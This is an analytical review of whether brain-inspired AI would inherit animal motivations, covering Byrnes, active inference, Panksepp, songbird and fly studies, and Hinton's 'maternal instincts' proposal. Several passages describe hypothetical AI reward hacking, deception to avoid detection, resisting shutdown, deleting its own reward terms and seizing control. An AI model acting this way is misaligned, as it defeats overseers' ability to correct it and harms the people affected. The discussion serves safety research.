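A reader suggested to Byrnes that the cortex might produce curiosity by itself, through the way it is organised. Byrnes replied that the cortex certainly adjusts its connections to predict better, but that this differs from a motive to reduce prediction errors. An animal with only that motive would be content to sit in a dark room. He accepts that signals from the cortex feed into the brain's calculation of reward, and that it is then a little arbitrary whether the circuit counts as part of the cortex or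 part of the reward system. If so, an engineer who copied the cortex would get the signals that curiosity requires but would still have to decide to reward them.

Class B contains the rest of the human drives, such as hunger, pain, fear of spiders, love, guilt and the sense of fairness. Byrnes doubts that general intelligence requires any of the social ones, because they vary so much among clearly intelligent people. He doesn't expect Class B drives to appear by default, because someone would have to discover how they work in the brain and then persuade developers to include them.

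Class C contains drives that no animal has. For example, programmers who want an AI to increase a company's bank balance will reward it for a higher balance. Byrnes expects this to work for a while and then fail catastrophically once the AI can find strategies such as hacking the bank. A drive to do whatever a supervisor wants would also belong in Class C, but he says nobody knows how to write one.

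Byrnes therefore expects a brain-like AGI to have, by default, a few drives from Class A and whatever its makers chose from Class C. This prediction depends more on programmers' habits than on neuroscience. The warehouse company already fits it, because it rewards its robot for parcels. A company that sold household robots might have more reason to copy social drives.

### From mild objectives to ruthless plans

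A machine with non-human motives need not be dangerous, but Byrnes argues that it probably would be. His *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) is a dialogue with an imaginary optimist about artificial superintelligence (ASI), who objects that ruthlessness is a strangely specific thing to expect. Byrnes agrees that a random object is very unlikely to be ruthless, but replies that a random object can't found a company either. An AI that builds innovative companies must have some way of finding actions that work, he says, and he knows of only two that could explain that ability.

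Byrnes thinks most of what language models can do comes from imitating people. He contrasts this with consequentialism, which here means having preferences about the future and searching for actions that bring it about. Reinforcement learning and planning algorithms work this way, and Byrnes holds that the human brain does too.

The search can make a machine with a mild objective act ruthlessly. If programmers reward a machine for making a person happy, a good enough planner will look for whatever makes happiness most likely, which may be drugging the person rather than keeping them company. If they penalise lying, the penalty applies only when someone notices, so the machine learns not to get caught. Byrnes restates the argument in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026), citing a student who used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a program that played five-in-a-row noughts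 and crosses on an infinite board. The program requested moves so far away that its opponent crashed, so it won by default.

A machine's values can also differ from its reward function, as Byrnes argued against Hawkins. In most designs, a part of the reward function that has not yet been triggered does not affect the machine's current values. A machine that understood its own code might delete that part before it took effect.

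Programmers already deal with such failures by watching what the program does, switching it off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes grants in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that this works well and will continue to work for some time. He expects it to fail when machines become good enough at planning to foresee the interruption, since they would then prepare for it, as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. Examples like the noughts-and-crosses program support only part of his argument. They show that these algorithms often find solutions their makers didn't intend. But that program had no model of its programmers, so it can't show that a more capable one would deceive them. Byrnes infers that deception from how planning works.

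The argument covers every system that chooses its actions by reinforcement learning and planning, without reference to the cortex. Being brain-like matters because a faithful copy of the brain's algorithms would be such a system, and by default it would lack the social drives that, on Byrnes's account, stop most people from being ruthless.

### How much of the cortex has to start out random

*"Learning from scratch" in the brain* gives four reasons to think that the cortex begins with no useful content. First, newborns' movements seem to depend mainly on the brainstem. Second, the uniformity of the cortex, on which Hawkins also relies, makes sense if training creates the differences between regions. Third, some layers of the cortex and cerebellum appear to mix their inputs at random, so whatever receives the mixture has to learn what it means. Byrnes doubts that a genome of less than a gigabyte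 could specify the connections of the 50 billion cells that do this mixing in the cerebellum. Fourth, the hypothesis has helped him explain many other facts about the brain. He puts the most weight on this reason, though it is the hardest for anyone else to check.

Many researchers reject the hypothesis. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker believe that the mind has innate modules, and others compare evolution to the pretraining of a neural network. A commenter under the post cited animals that had never seen anything because experimenters had kept their eyelids closed. Neurons in their visual cortex still responded selectively to lines at particular angles. Byrnes asked whether this would hold without retinal waves, spontaneous activity in the eye that might train the cortex before birth. The commenter answered that blocking the waves disrupts the cortex substantially, which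 is compatible with Byrnes's view, but also doubted that anyone can say when a brain is "initialised", since it grows and prunes connections while already active.

This dispute has limited bearing on whether AI systems inherit drives, because a built-in sensitivity to lines is not a motive. Engineers who copy the cortex's learning algorithm may well start it with random connection strengths, which would lose whatever evolution had stored there. The commenter's point that innate information can also be present in the learning rule and the architecture is harder to dismiss, because engineers do copy those. Byrnes's conclusion could hold even if the cortex has innate content, as long as its architecture and learning rule contain no source of reward. His four reasons support that condition only indirectly.

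The hypothesis matters more for Thought Assessors. If the cortex contained an innate concept such as "friend", always in the same neurons, evolution could have attached a reward to it directly and would have had less need for learned predictors.

### Whether AGI will take this form

Marblestone says in Asterisk that if large language models are enough for general intelligence, we can learn little about AI safety from Byrnes's model of the brain. But some people are trying to build the kind of system that worries Byrnes. His list in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* includes Sutton's Oak Lab, the reinforcement-learning researcher David Silver's company Ineffable Intelligence, Numenta and Byrnes's own employer. It also includes Yann LeCun's company, AMI Labs, though LeCun doesn't expect AI to have a survival instinct.

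Byrnes doesn't think language models avoid the problem. In the discussion under his February post, he imagines sealing millions of AIs in a box for thousands of years, with no human input, and opening it to find as much new science and technology as humanity has produced since 30,000 BC. He argues that the AIs would have to test new ideas against an objective to decide which to keep, or errors would build up until the process went wrong. As they learned more, the influence of the human examples would fade. He expects another kind of AI to replace language models if they can't do this, and if someone modifies them so that they can, he expects the changes to make them ruthless.

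A commenter thought it more than 50 per cent likely that AI would stay nice, because developers could train its character at the start and keep training it as it learned. The commenter was less confident about superintelligence. According to another comment, people interpret new experiences through their existing values, which often strengthens those values. Byrnes doubts that a good character would survive unlimited learning without human input. Nobody has run anything like the sealed box, and success on research problems that people set and check doesn't show what would happen inside it.

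His claim that only imitation and consequentialism can explain impressive feats is also open to doubt. When commenters asked how he knew, he conceded that conventional programming can also achieve some impressive feats, though not superintelligence. He added that if another promising approach existed, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. This argument is a reasonable guide to current research, but it doesn't prove that no other approach is possible.

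### Whether the reward function decides what the machine wants

Some critics object that reinforcement learning doesn't produce agents that want reward. On one such view, shard theory, training gives an agent many partial values that different situations activate. Byrnes accepts in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* that no agent maximises its reward function perfectly. He replies that a lack of concern for people makes an agent ruthless, and that a machine that wants a mixture of office supplies lacks that concern just as much as one that wants only paperclips.

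He also doubts that a machine that happened to be kind would become kinder under a simple reward. If its programmers reward it whenever a supervisor smiles, it is more likely to end up wanting smiles than to be kind, because smiles are an easier concept to learn, come closer in time to the reward, and match it more exactly.

These are good replies to anyone who expects kindness to emerge on its own, but they don't show that a machine has to care about people to be safe. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that a machine's motives need not closely resemble human ones, as long as they produce safe behaviour whenever the machine has a chance to go rogue. A strong aversion to deceiving anyone might be enough, even without anything like a human conscience behind it. The essay acknowledges that a machine with long-term aims might still look for a strategy that its other motives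 failed to rule out.

Byrnes concedes part of this in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*. He traces the pursuit of power and self-protection to preferences about the distant future. People have such preferences mixed with others, and human societies have still developed science and a global economy. As far as he knows, brain-like AGI could have a similar mixture, but nobody knows how to produce it. He expects a machine with no preferences about the future to achieve little and to lose out to less cautious competitors. He therefore claims that ruthlessness is likely unless someone works out how to produce the mixture, a problem he thinks is probably solvable. He calls this way of building AGI terrifying but not "guaranteed-fatal".

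Humans are the obvious counterexample, since they plan and learn from reward, yet most aren't sociopaths. Byrnes attributes this to an unusual reward function that includes what he calls Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. A commenter on the February post thought no such specific rewards were needed, arguing that people who seemed to be good allies did well in evolution, and that many came to care sincerely because pretending to care is difficult. The commenter thought developers could select AI systems the same way, with the advantage of being able to inspect their internal workings.

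Byrnes answered that pretence is tiring mainly for people who feel bad about it. Anyone can follow the plot of a television programme and then talk about the actors without confusing the two. If inspection showed that a machine was scheming, training away the signs might only teach it to hide the scheming. He also pointed out that evolution selected among reward functions, whereas AI researchers normally write one and train a system on it. In the July post he cites an estimate by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra which implies that evolution used about as much computation as training GPT-5 a quadrillion times. Researchers could search a much smaller set of reward functions, but Byrnes expects every reward function they could write today to produce a ruthless machine. The commenter's proposal therefore works only if researchers first have a design that sometimes produces a kind machine.

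Byrnes has said he would "DEFINITELY feel confused" if a company skipped pretraining on human text, trained a system from random connections on tasks with checkable answers, and got a capable AI that wasn't psychopathic. He would be less troubled by the same result from a system that started as a language model but moved far away from it.

He is less certain about the effect of upbringing. His revised series compares a brain-like AGI to a grown-up child who has moved to a distant city. Whatever its programmers taught it, it would keep learning and settle into habits that suited its innate disposition and its surroundings. He therefore advises programmers to concentrate on the reward function and mostly ignore the machine's upbringing. But he wrote under the February post that, for all he knew, a human might need to grow up with a human body, in a human community, at human speed, to turn out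 nice. In that case a builder could copy the human reward function exactly and still not get human motives.

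## Whether motivation can be separated from the rest of the brain

Hawkins and Byrnes both assume that one part of the brain learns and another produces motivation, and that an engineer can copy the first and write a substitute for the second. Several neuroscientists doubt that the two can be separated so neatly. If they are right, the warehouse company would have to choose between a clever brain-inspired robot with something of an animal's motivation and a robot that has neither the motivation nor the cleverness.

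### The case that feeling runs through thinking

Luiz Pessoa, a neuroscientist who studies how emotion and cognition interact, has applied this idea to robots in an essay excerpted in *Do intelligent robots need emotion?* (Bownds, 2017). Pessoa wants designers to integrate cognition and emotion throughout the machine, because the parts of the brain that process emotion are not neatly separated from those that handle perception, reasoning and action. He thinks adding emotion-related components to a machine's architecture, as other researchers had proposed, isn't enough.

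The anatomy gives him some support. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, one part of the amygdala exchanges signals with much of the cortex, and signals from the amygdala alter attention, working memory and decisions. The prefrontal cortex can strengthen the amygdala's responses as well as dampen them, so it does more than restrain impulses. An engineer who traced the circuits for attention would repeatedly find signals about what matters to the animal.

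Antonio Damasio proposes that those signals help people make decisions. In his somatic marker hypothesis, someone who considers an option feels a trace of the bodily feeling that similar options produced in the past, which marks the option as promising or bad before the person has reasoned about it. Without such markers, people would have too many options to compare, so emotion is part of how they manage to think in the time they have.

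Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist and psychoanalyst, ties feeling to intelligence even more closely. In *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* (2019), he argues that the elementary form of consciousness is affect, the feeling that things are going well or badly. He attributes it to an extended form of homeostasis in the upper brainstem. In the reconstruction of his view in *Bayesian theories of consciousness*, feeling lets an animal regulate itself in situations it did not predict. Breathing normally needs no feeling, for example, but someone in a smoke-filled room feels short of air and has to work out what to do. General intelligence could also fairly be described as the ability to cope with unpredicted situations.

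Together these views make a serious argument that motivation is hard to separate from the rest of the brain. Brains evolved to keep bodies alive, and the circuits that do this also influence what an animal attends to, how much it explores, what it remembers and when it stops deliberating. An engineer who leaves these circuits out must either give up those abilities or build a replacement, with internal quantities that rise and fall, compete with one another and affect everything else the machine does. A robot with such a replacement would have internal states that behave like drives, even if it never wanted food or company.

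### Preferences written as predictions

Active inference, a theory developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, is a mathematical version of this position. A reinforcement learner has a reward function separate from its model of the world. An active-inference agent has a single model that predicts what it will sense, and it prefers the states that the model predicts it will be in. The agent tries to avoid surprise, defined as −ln p(o), where p(o) is the probability the model gives to an observation o.

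Calculating surprise exactly is usually impossible, so the theory uses free energy, a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise. *What is mood?* explains that, under some simplifying assumptions, surprise amounts to prediction error weighted by precision, the brain's estimate of how reliable a signal is. The brain can reduce the error by changing its predictions or by acting so that its sensations match them.

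Suppose an animal's model predicts a body temperature μ of 37 °C, with a standard deviation σ of 0.5. Apart from a constant, the surprise at a temperature x is

(x − μ)² / 2σ²

At 38.5 °C this comes to 4.5. The animal could remove the surprise by predicting 38.5 °C from now on, but an animal that did this would soon die. The prediction therefore stays fixed, and the animal sweats or looks for shade.

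Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who holds that the brain's predictive machinery exists primarily to regulate the body, developed a version of this idea with Friston. *Conscious experience and emotion* describes their account, in which predictions about the body serve as homeostatic set points. Any difference between a prediction and the signals arriving from the body drives the nerves that control organs such as the heart. For a single need, the surprise grows with the square of the distance from the set point, as drive does in Keramati and Gutkin's formula with n = 4 and m = 2.

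To choose between plans, the agent looks for the one with the lowest expected free energy, G:

G(plan) = − E[ln p(o | C)] − E[information gained]

E is the average over the plan's possible outcomes, and C is the agent's preferences. If a warehouse robot's preferences assign probability 0.9 to seeing a parcel on the right shelf and 0.1 to seeing it on the wrong one, a correct placement carries a penalty of 0.11 and a mistake carries a penalty of 2.30. When a smudged label leaves two shelves equally likely, a guess carries an average penalty of 1.20. Looking more closely at the label gains ln 2, or 0.69, in information and lets the robot then place the parcel correctly. The robot therefore investigates without a separate reward for curiosity.

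This also answers Byrnes's remark that an animal that only wanted to reduce prediction errors would sit in a dark room. If the animal's model predicts regular meals, a dark room without food becomes more and more surprising. But that answer depends entirely on the prediction of meals, which evolution had to build in.

In a machine too, C plays the role of a reward function, and someone has to specify it. A designer who already has a reward function r can convert it into preferences by making p(o | C) proportional to eʳ. The theory also doesn't say where in a brain the fixed predictions are stored, and Solms himself puts the mechanism of affect in the brainstem, which Hawkins and Byrnes would leave out. Active inference therefore bears mainly on dynamics. An engineer who adopted it would get a machine that seeks information and tries to reach certain states and stay in them. Candia-Rivera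 (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, points out that such a machine aims to minimise expected free energy, which isn't the same as explicitly regulating resources such as energy. It would have a need for energy only if its designer wrote one into its preferences.

### Panksepp's seven systems

People who think emotion pervades the mind often cite Jaak Panksepp, who spent nearly fifty years studying emotional circuits in mammals. Yet his experiments are among the best evidence that motivation has a source of its own. He wrote the names of his seven emotional systems in capitals to distinguish them from the everyday words:

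- SEEKING makes an animal explore, forage and pursue things it hasn't found yet.
- LUST drives mating.
- CARE attaches parents to their young.
- PLAY produces the rough-and-tumble of young mammals.
- FEAR produces escape and avoidance.
- RAGE appears when something blocks an animal's movement or its access to a resource.
- PANIC, also called GRIEF, is the distress of separation from a companion or parent.

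Panksepp's school classes hunger and thirst separately, as homeostatic affects, so they are not on the list. All seven systems would count as innate drives in the sense used here.

*Affect before diagnosis* (White, 2026) reviews the evidence that these emotional systems lie below the cortex. The sites where electrical stimulation reliably triggers these emotions are in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and it takes less current there than in the cortex. When animals can control the stimulation, they turn it on at some sites and cut it short at others.

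Studies of people provide similar evidence. Surgeons treat Parkinson's disease with electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain, and this has occasionally set off laughter or crying in patients with no history of such episodes. The patients who laughed said they felt real mirth, while those who cried did not feel sad. By contrast, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield spent decades stimulating the exposed cortex of awake patients, which produced sensations, movements and fragments of memory but did not reliably produce emotions. Stroke patients provide further evidence. Some with damage to the cortex cannot smile on request but still smile when something amuses them, and some with deeper damage can smile on request but do not smile when amused.

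White concludes that the cortex restrains emotion and never produces it. This goes somewhat too far, because the review of human stimulation studies that White cites found only a strong tendency, which allows for exceptions. A small current might also fail to reproduce an emotion that depended on a pattern of activity across many scattered cortical neurons. Still, the stimulation experiments show that activity below the cortex is enough to start behaviour typical of particular drives. They provide less evidence about how drives change over time, because an electrode overrides the processes by which a need normally builds up and fades.

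### Animals without a cortex

Surgeons can test the same claim by removing the cortex. In the early twentieth century, Robert Woodworth and Charles Sherrington did this to cats while studying pain, and the cats bared their teeth, growled and hissed. According to *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands*, the two men called these reactions "pseudaffective reflexes" because they assumed that a cat without a cortex could show anger but not feel it. Panksepp and Solms think such animals do feel something. The disagreement matters less to an engineer than the behaviour, since a robot that attacks people is dangerous whether or not it feels angry.

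Reflexes are not yet motives, so later experiments looked at longer-lasting, more flexible behaviour. In *Effects of neonatal decortication on the social play of juvenile rats*, Panksepp, Normansell and colleagues (1994) removed the cortex of newborn rats and watched them play as juveniles. When two such rats played together, they pinned each other about half as often as normal rats and for less time, but they were just as vigorous overall and invited play just as often. When a rat without a cortex played with an intact one, the number of pins did not differ from normal.

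The operated rats seem to have wanted to play but had trouble feeling and controlling what they were doing, which may explain why pinning declined. Removing only the parietal cortex, which processes touch, reduced pinning by 65 per cent. Numbing the rats' upper backs with a local anaesthetic reduced pinning in intact rats and abolished it in those without a parietal cortex.

White recounts a laboratory exercise in which Panksepp asked sixteen graduate students to watch pairs of rats for half an hour. One rat in each pair had lost its cortex at three days old, and the other had undergone a sham operation. Twelve students misidentified which rat had no cortex, mostly because that rat seemed more interested in its surroundings. If all sixteen had guessed at random, twelve or more would have been wrong about 4 per cent of the time. The exercise is good evidence that the difference was hard to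 see, but weaker evidence for White's view that losing the cortex makes an animal more exploratory.

Rats without a cortex can also learn for reward. *The autonomic nervous system and the brainstem* describes an experiment by the psychologist David Oakley, who removed 98.8 per cent of the neocortex from one group of rats and trained them alongside intact rats to choose between two doors for food. Both groups needed the same number of trials to complete the preliminary training. *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* reviews other experiments in which rats still found stimulation below the cortex rewarding after their cortex had been removed.

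The animals do lose a good deal. *Hierarchical motor control in mammals and machines* quotes an early description of a cat that, in the days after the operation, walked into a corner and kept pushing its head against the wall, though it later learned to turn aside. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* reports that rats without nearly all of their neocortex still feed, groom and fight, but often at the wrong time or place. The cortex apparently matches drives to the animal's circumstances.

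The nearest equivalent in humans is hydranencephaly, a condition in which fluid replaces most or all of the cerebral hemispheres before birth. The neuroscientist Björn Merker described affected children who smile, laugh, fuss and cry in response to what happens around them, and who treat familiar people differently from strangers. Merker acknowledged that some of these children may have retained some cortex.

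These findings are strong evidence that play, anger and the appetite for food have sources outside the cortex, since all three survive without it. But the warehouse company keeps the cortex and discards the rest, which is the opposite of what the surgeons did. Removing the cortex can't show whether it has additional motives of its own. Nobody can run the reverse experiment on an animal, because severe damage to the upper brainstem usually causes a coma. The cortex then does very little, but this may only mean that it needs the brainstem to keep it awake.

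### What the count of cell types shows

Marblestone finds further support for a separate steering system in a map of the mouse brain. In *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023) measured which genes were active in almost 4.4 million cell nuclei from 92 places in the brain. They grouped the nuclei into 4,998 types, 97 per cent of them neurons. To compare regions, they counted the types needed to account for 95 per cent of the cells mapped in each. The midbrain was the most diverse by this measure, followed by the hypothalamus and the two lower parts of the brainstem.

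A second atlas, published on the same day, gave similar results. In *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) found 517 types of excitatory neuron in the whole cortex, including the hippocampus and the areas for smell. They found 1,404 types of neuron in the hypothalamus and the neighbouring extended amygdala, and 2,471 in the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum.

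Marblestone argues in Asterisk that this is what one would expect if the cortex is a general learner and species-specific instructions evolved elsewhere in the brain. A learner needs only a generic scaffold and a learning algorithm, while a steering system needs a separate circuit for each thing it has to recognise or reward.

The inference is reasonable but indirect. The brainstem also controls breathing, posture and eye movements, so many of its cell types may have nothing to do with motivation. Yao and colleagues also found that the many cell types in the lower part of the brain closely resemble one another, while the fewer types in the upper part differ greatly, so counting types exaggerates the contrast. A region with few cell types could also still contain innate information in its wiring.

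The atlas also complicates Byrnes's version of the boundary. He assigns the amygdala to the part that learns and the hypothalamus to the part that steers. But Yao and colleagues grouped the extended amygdala with the hypothalamus because their neurons are so similar, and there is no sharp break between the cell types at the front of the hypothalamus and those of the amygdala. Byrnes could still be right, because gene activity doesn't determine what a circuit does, but an engineer who wanted to separate the two parts where he does would get little help from the cell types.

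### People who lack a drive, and people who can't decide

Byrnes thinks people with unusual drives are clearly no less intelligent than others, which suggests that intelligence doesn't depend on the full set of human drives. He has known high-functioning sociopaths who understood people, science and technology and carried out elaborate plans, although their social instincts were very different from most people's. He says social drives also differ in people with autism or schizophrenia, and he mentions a patient known as S.M., who has no amygdala and largely lacks negative social emotions.

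This is good evidence that general intelligence doesn't require any particular social drive. It doesn't show that intelligence would survive losing all drives at once, because everyone on Byrnes's list still feels hunger and takes an interest in something. S.M. has also lost some of what Byrnes classifies as the learning part of the brain, so she is not an example of intelligence without steering.

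Damasio's patients seem to support the opposite conclusion, since they could reason but made ruinous decisions. Many of them had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. In 1994 Damasio's group gave such patients a card game with four decks. Two decks paid $100 in play money for every card, but occasional penalties led to a net loss of $250 over ten cards. The other two paid only $50 a card but gave a net gain of $250 over ten cards. Healthy players gradually moved to the decks with smaller payments, while the patients kept returning to the losing decks.

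In a follow-up, healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, even before they could explain what was wrong with it. The patients didn't, and some kept choosing the bad decks after working out which ones they were. But they did react physically after winning or losing money. Apparently their reward signals worked, but they lacked a connection between the option in front of them and the outcomes of similar options in the past.

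In reinforcement learning terms, that looks like a fault in the value function. The patients therefore support Damasio's claim that reasoning alone isn't enough to make good decisions. But any machine that learns from reward already has a value function, which could assign value to delivering parcels. The damage was also in the cortex, which complicates the claim that the cortex only supplies maps. If part of the cortex stores how good things are, a faithful copy would include a mechanism for valuing things, though not any particular thing to value. The evidence concerns that mechanism and how it learns, and has almost no bearing on hunger or fear.

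### Chemicals that reach the whole cortex

Neuromodulators such as dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline are a better example of motivation mixed into the cortex's ordinary work. They reach most of the cortex and affect how strongly neurons respond and how readily their connections change. A complete description of the cortex's learning rule would have to include them.

The cells that make serotonin, histamine and dopamine are mostly outside the cortex. In the mouse atlas, Yao and colleagues found serotonin neurons only in a set of brainstem nuclei, histamine neurons only in one nucleus of the hypothalamus, and most dopamine neurons in the midbrain. An engineer who copied only the cortex would therefore get the receptors for these chemicals without the cells that release them, and would have to decide what signals the receptors should get.

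Candia-Rivera describes how such a signal could work in a machine. The machine chooses an action a in situation s with a probability proportional to

exp( Q(s, a) / τ(v) )

Q is the value an agent expects from an action, v is the agent's internal condition, and τ is called the temperature. Suppose a robot expects a value of 2 from a familiar route and 1 from an unfamiliar one. At a temperature of 1, it takes the familiar route 73 per cent of the time. If a low battery reduced the temperature to 0.25, the robot would take the familiar route 98 per cent of the time. If a low battery instead raised the temperature to 4, the robot would take that route only 56 per cent of the time.

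The robot's condition would then influence all its choices, even those unrelated to its battery. That is a motivational dynamic in Pessoa's sense, and an engineer could copy it without copying any particular drive. But the architecture doesn't determine which way the influence goes. Candia-Rivera notes that in biology, poor condition can make behaviour either more cautious or more exploratory, and a designer could choose either or keep the temperature constant.

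### A reward that the bird has to learn

Songbirds are a harder case for separating the learner from the source of its rewards. A young male zebra finch memorises an adult tutor's song, then practises alone, without being fed for singing well, until his own song matches it. *Correctness is its own reward* says that such a learner has to build an internal reward function from its own idea of a good performance.

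In 2016 Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues, in *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, recorded from 125 neurons in the part of the midbrain that contains dopamine neurons, in 26 finches. Slightly less than half the times a bird sang a particular syllable, a computer played a 50-millisecond snippet of sound over it, so that the bird heard itself make a mistake. Seventeen of the neurons responded differently to distorted and undistorted syllables. Their firing fell by an average of 75 per cent after a distorted syllable and rose by 77 per cent at the moment when an expected distortion didn't come.

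The neurons' responses look like the reward prediction error that drives learning for food or water. In ten birds, the researchers distorted one syllable about half the time and another about a fifth of the time. An undistorted version of the frequently distorted syllable raised firing by 67 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for the other, so the neurons responded more when a good result was less expected. When the researchers played the same recordings to birds that were not singing, the neurons did not distinguish between distorted and undistorted songs, which suggests that the distortion counted as an error only in the bird's own singing.

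These signals probably teach the bird. The error signal appeared in 13 of the 14 neurons that the researchers showed to connect to Area X, a region that finches need for learning songs. Kasdin, Duffy and Gadagkar (2025) cite experiments in which researchers used light to activate dopamine fibres in Area X whenever a bird sang a syllable at a high pitch, and the bird began to sing the syllable higher.

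The genome cannot contain the tutor's song, so the bird must judge its own singing against a memory. Chen, Puzerey and colleagues (2019), in *Songbird Ventral Pallidum Sends Diverse Performance Error Signals to Dopaminergic Midbrain*, traced part of the pathway that carries these judgments to the dopamine neurons. The ventral pallidum, deep in the forebrain, receives signals from the bird's hearing areas and song system and sends information about errors to those neurons. The part of the brain that learns therefore helps calculate the reward that trains it.

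Marblestone accepts this and reads it as support for Byrnes. In his account, the bird first learns something like a Thought Assessor for how well its song matches the tutor's, and an innate instinct makes a match rewarding. The steering system also controls when the assessment counts, since the error signals fade when the male sings to a female. Marblestone's reading is plausible, but it changes what separability means, because the innate part now contains an instruction for obtaining a reward function from experience instead of the reward function itself.

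A bird may also have several reward functions at once. *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds* reports that fewer than 15 per cent of the midbrain's dopamine neurons connect to the song system, and that these are the ones that signal errors in song. Many of the others became more active when the birds heard a burst of noise. The noise is thus a punishment for one learning system and possibly a reward for another, which might explain why it can make a finch stop singing a certain way and yet attract it to a place.

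A machine built with a copy of the song system would not inherit a taste for any particular song, but its engineer would not be choosing its reward function in the way Byrnes describes either. The engineer would choose only how the machine acquires its standards. For example, a warehouse robot that learned its standards by memorising how an older machine worked might come to value careless stacking because the older machine stacked carelessly.

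### Twenty ways to teach a fly

Marblestone also cites the fruit fly's twenty or so kinds of dopamine neuron in support of Byrnes, and their wiring supports the argument well. *The neuronal architecture of the mushroom body* maps the fly's centre for learning about smells, where about 2,000 neurons represent odours. The fibres of these neurons run through 15 compartments, and each kind of dopamine neuron reaches only one or two. The dopamine neurons, rather than the odour neurons, determine whether a smell is good or bad, by changing connections within a compartment.

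*The connectome of the adult Drosophila mushroom body provides insights into function*, which used a more detailed wiring map, sorts most of these neurons into six types that generally signal punishment and 15 that generally signal reward. Each punishment type has one cell on each side of the brain, and that cell branches widely through its compartments. Each reward type has three to 26 cells, each covering only part of a compartment.

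The different types of dopamine neuron also form memories differently. Aso and Rubin (2016), in *Dopaminergic neurons write and update memories with cell-type-specific rules*, used light to activate one type at a time while flies smelled an odour. The types differed in how much training a memory needed, how quickly it faded and how easily it could be replaced. Activating a single type could create an aversive memory, weaken one or create an attractive memory, depending on whether the activation came before or after the odour.

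In the fly, the learning rule and the source of reward are physically separate but fitted to each other. An engineer could replace the fly's sugar and shock sensors with parcel sensors, which supports Byrnes's view about particular drives. But the compartments would still follow rules that evolved for a fly, so some of the new signals would create lasting memories and others would create memories that fade. Copying this system would therefore reproduce part of the dynamics of the fly's motivation without reproducing what the fly seeks or avoids.

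### Copying parts without understanding them

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) raises a related worry about builders who don't know what they are copying. Bostrom, a philosopher, distinguishes emulating an entire human brain in software from building what he calls neuromorphic AI, which combines some of the brain's methods with other techniques. An accurate emulation would at least have the motives of the person it was copied from. A neuromorphic system might lack those motives, and its builders might understand it less well than a system they had designed from first principles. Bostrom therefore suspects that neuromorphic AI could be the most dangerous of these approaches.

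This could happen in a system modeled on the fly's brain. Engineers might copy the mushroom body because it learns quickly from few examples, see that the copy works, and never discover that some of its channels lose memories faster than others. The machine might then remember punishments but forget rewards, and become steadily more cautious without anything in its specification to explain why.

The risk of copying a drive unintentionally depends on what engineers copy. Engineers who write down an algorithm, such as the prediction-error rule, know what it contains, but those who reproduce a wiring map neuron by neuron may not. The unclear border between the amygdala and the hypothalamus would make it hard for them to know what they had left out. Even so, an entire drive is unlikely to survive by accident in a machine that has no body, because a copied circuit for thirst, for example, does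 nothing without a signal about the state of the blood.

### What a brain needs and what a machine needs

Most of the evidence that motivation can't be separated from the rest of the brain concerns what brains need, and machines often have another way of meeting the same need. The cortex depends on the brainstem to stay awake, but a computer has a power supply. Neuromodulators adjust how fast the cortex learns, and engineers can instead lower a machine's learning rate on a fixed schedule. People may need gut feelings because they think slowly and have little time, while a machine can examine more options or rely on a value function it learned earlier.

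Some functions of motivation are harder to leave out. Any machine that acts has to rank its options, so it needs some counterpart to what Damasio's patients had lost. It also has to decide when to explore and when to stop. The case for copied dynamics is most convincing for a robot that works alone for months with a limited battery and parts that wear out, because competing internal needs might be the most practical way for it to make these decisions. A program that answers questions in a data centre has much less use for such needs.

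Pessoa and Candia-Rivera both recommend that designers build emotion or internal regulation into their machines. These recommendations fit poorly with the stronger claim that anyone who copies the brain's abilities will also copy its motivation. If that were true, designers would not have to add motivation separately. Candia-Rivera also observes that artificial agents typically don't regulate themselves and rely on objectives that people set.

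## Proposals to copy human and animal drives on purpose

Other researchers think designers should add drives to make AI safer. They expect machines to become more capable than people, and they want those machines to care about people in roughly the way animals care about their young or people care about their friends. If they are right, the warehouse company was wrong to copy only the cortex, because that left out kindness as well as hunger and fear.

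### Hinton's maternal machines

Geoffrey Hinton made the best-known proposal of this kind in August 2025, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports that Hinton expects any smart AI agent to adopt two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. He doesn't think people can control a more intelligent machine by force. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother, so he wants developers to give AI "maternal instincts".

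In *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, an interview that December with Zhao (2025), Hinton said that evolution did a lot to give babies this control. A mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, hormones reward her for looking after it, and she wants the best for it however clever it is. He accepts that people would be the babies and no longer in charge, which he expects the heads of technology companies to dislike. He thinks only other AI mothers could restrain one that went rogue.

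A superintelligent machine might be able to rewrite its own code and delete its maternal instinct. Hinton answered that most mothers wouldn't switch off theirs even if it made their lives easier, because they know the baby would suffer. This is a good argument within limits, since a machine that cares about people has a reason to go on caring. But the same applies to any other motive, such as wanting only to put parcels on shelves. The argument therefore doesn't help with installing the instinct, and a machine would protect a flawed version as firmly as a good one.

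Hinton has repeated the proposal several times in 2026. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) recounts an example he gave in September, in which people tell an AI to reduce atmospheric carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent machine might decide to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that nobody meant that. Hinton thought greater intelligence might make people safer if the machine's main concern was their well-being, but said that current systems mainly aim to achieve whatever goal they have. He conceded that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from people, because that would be the way to get things done.

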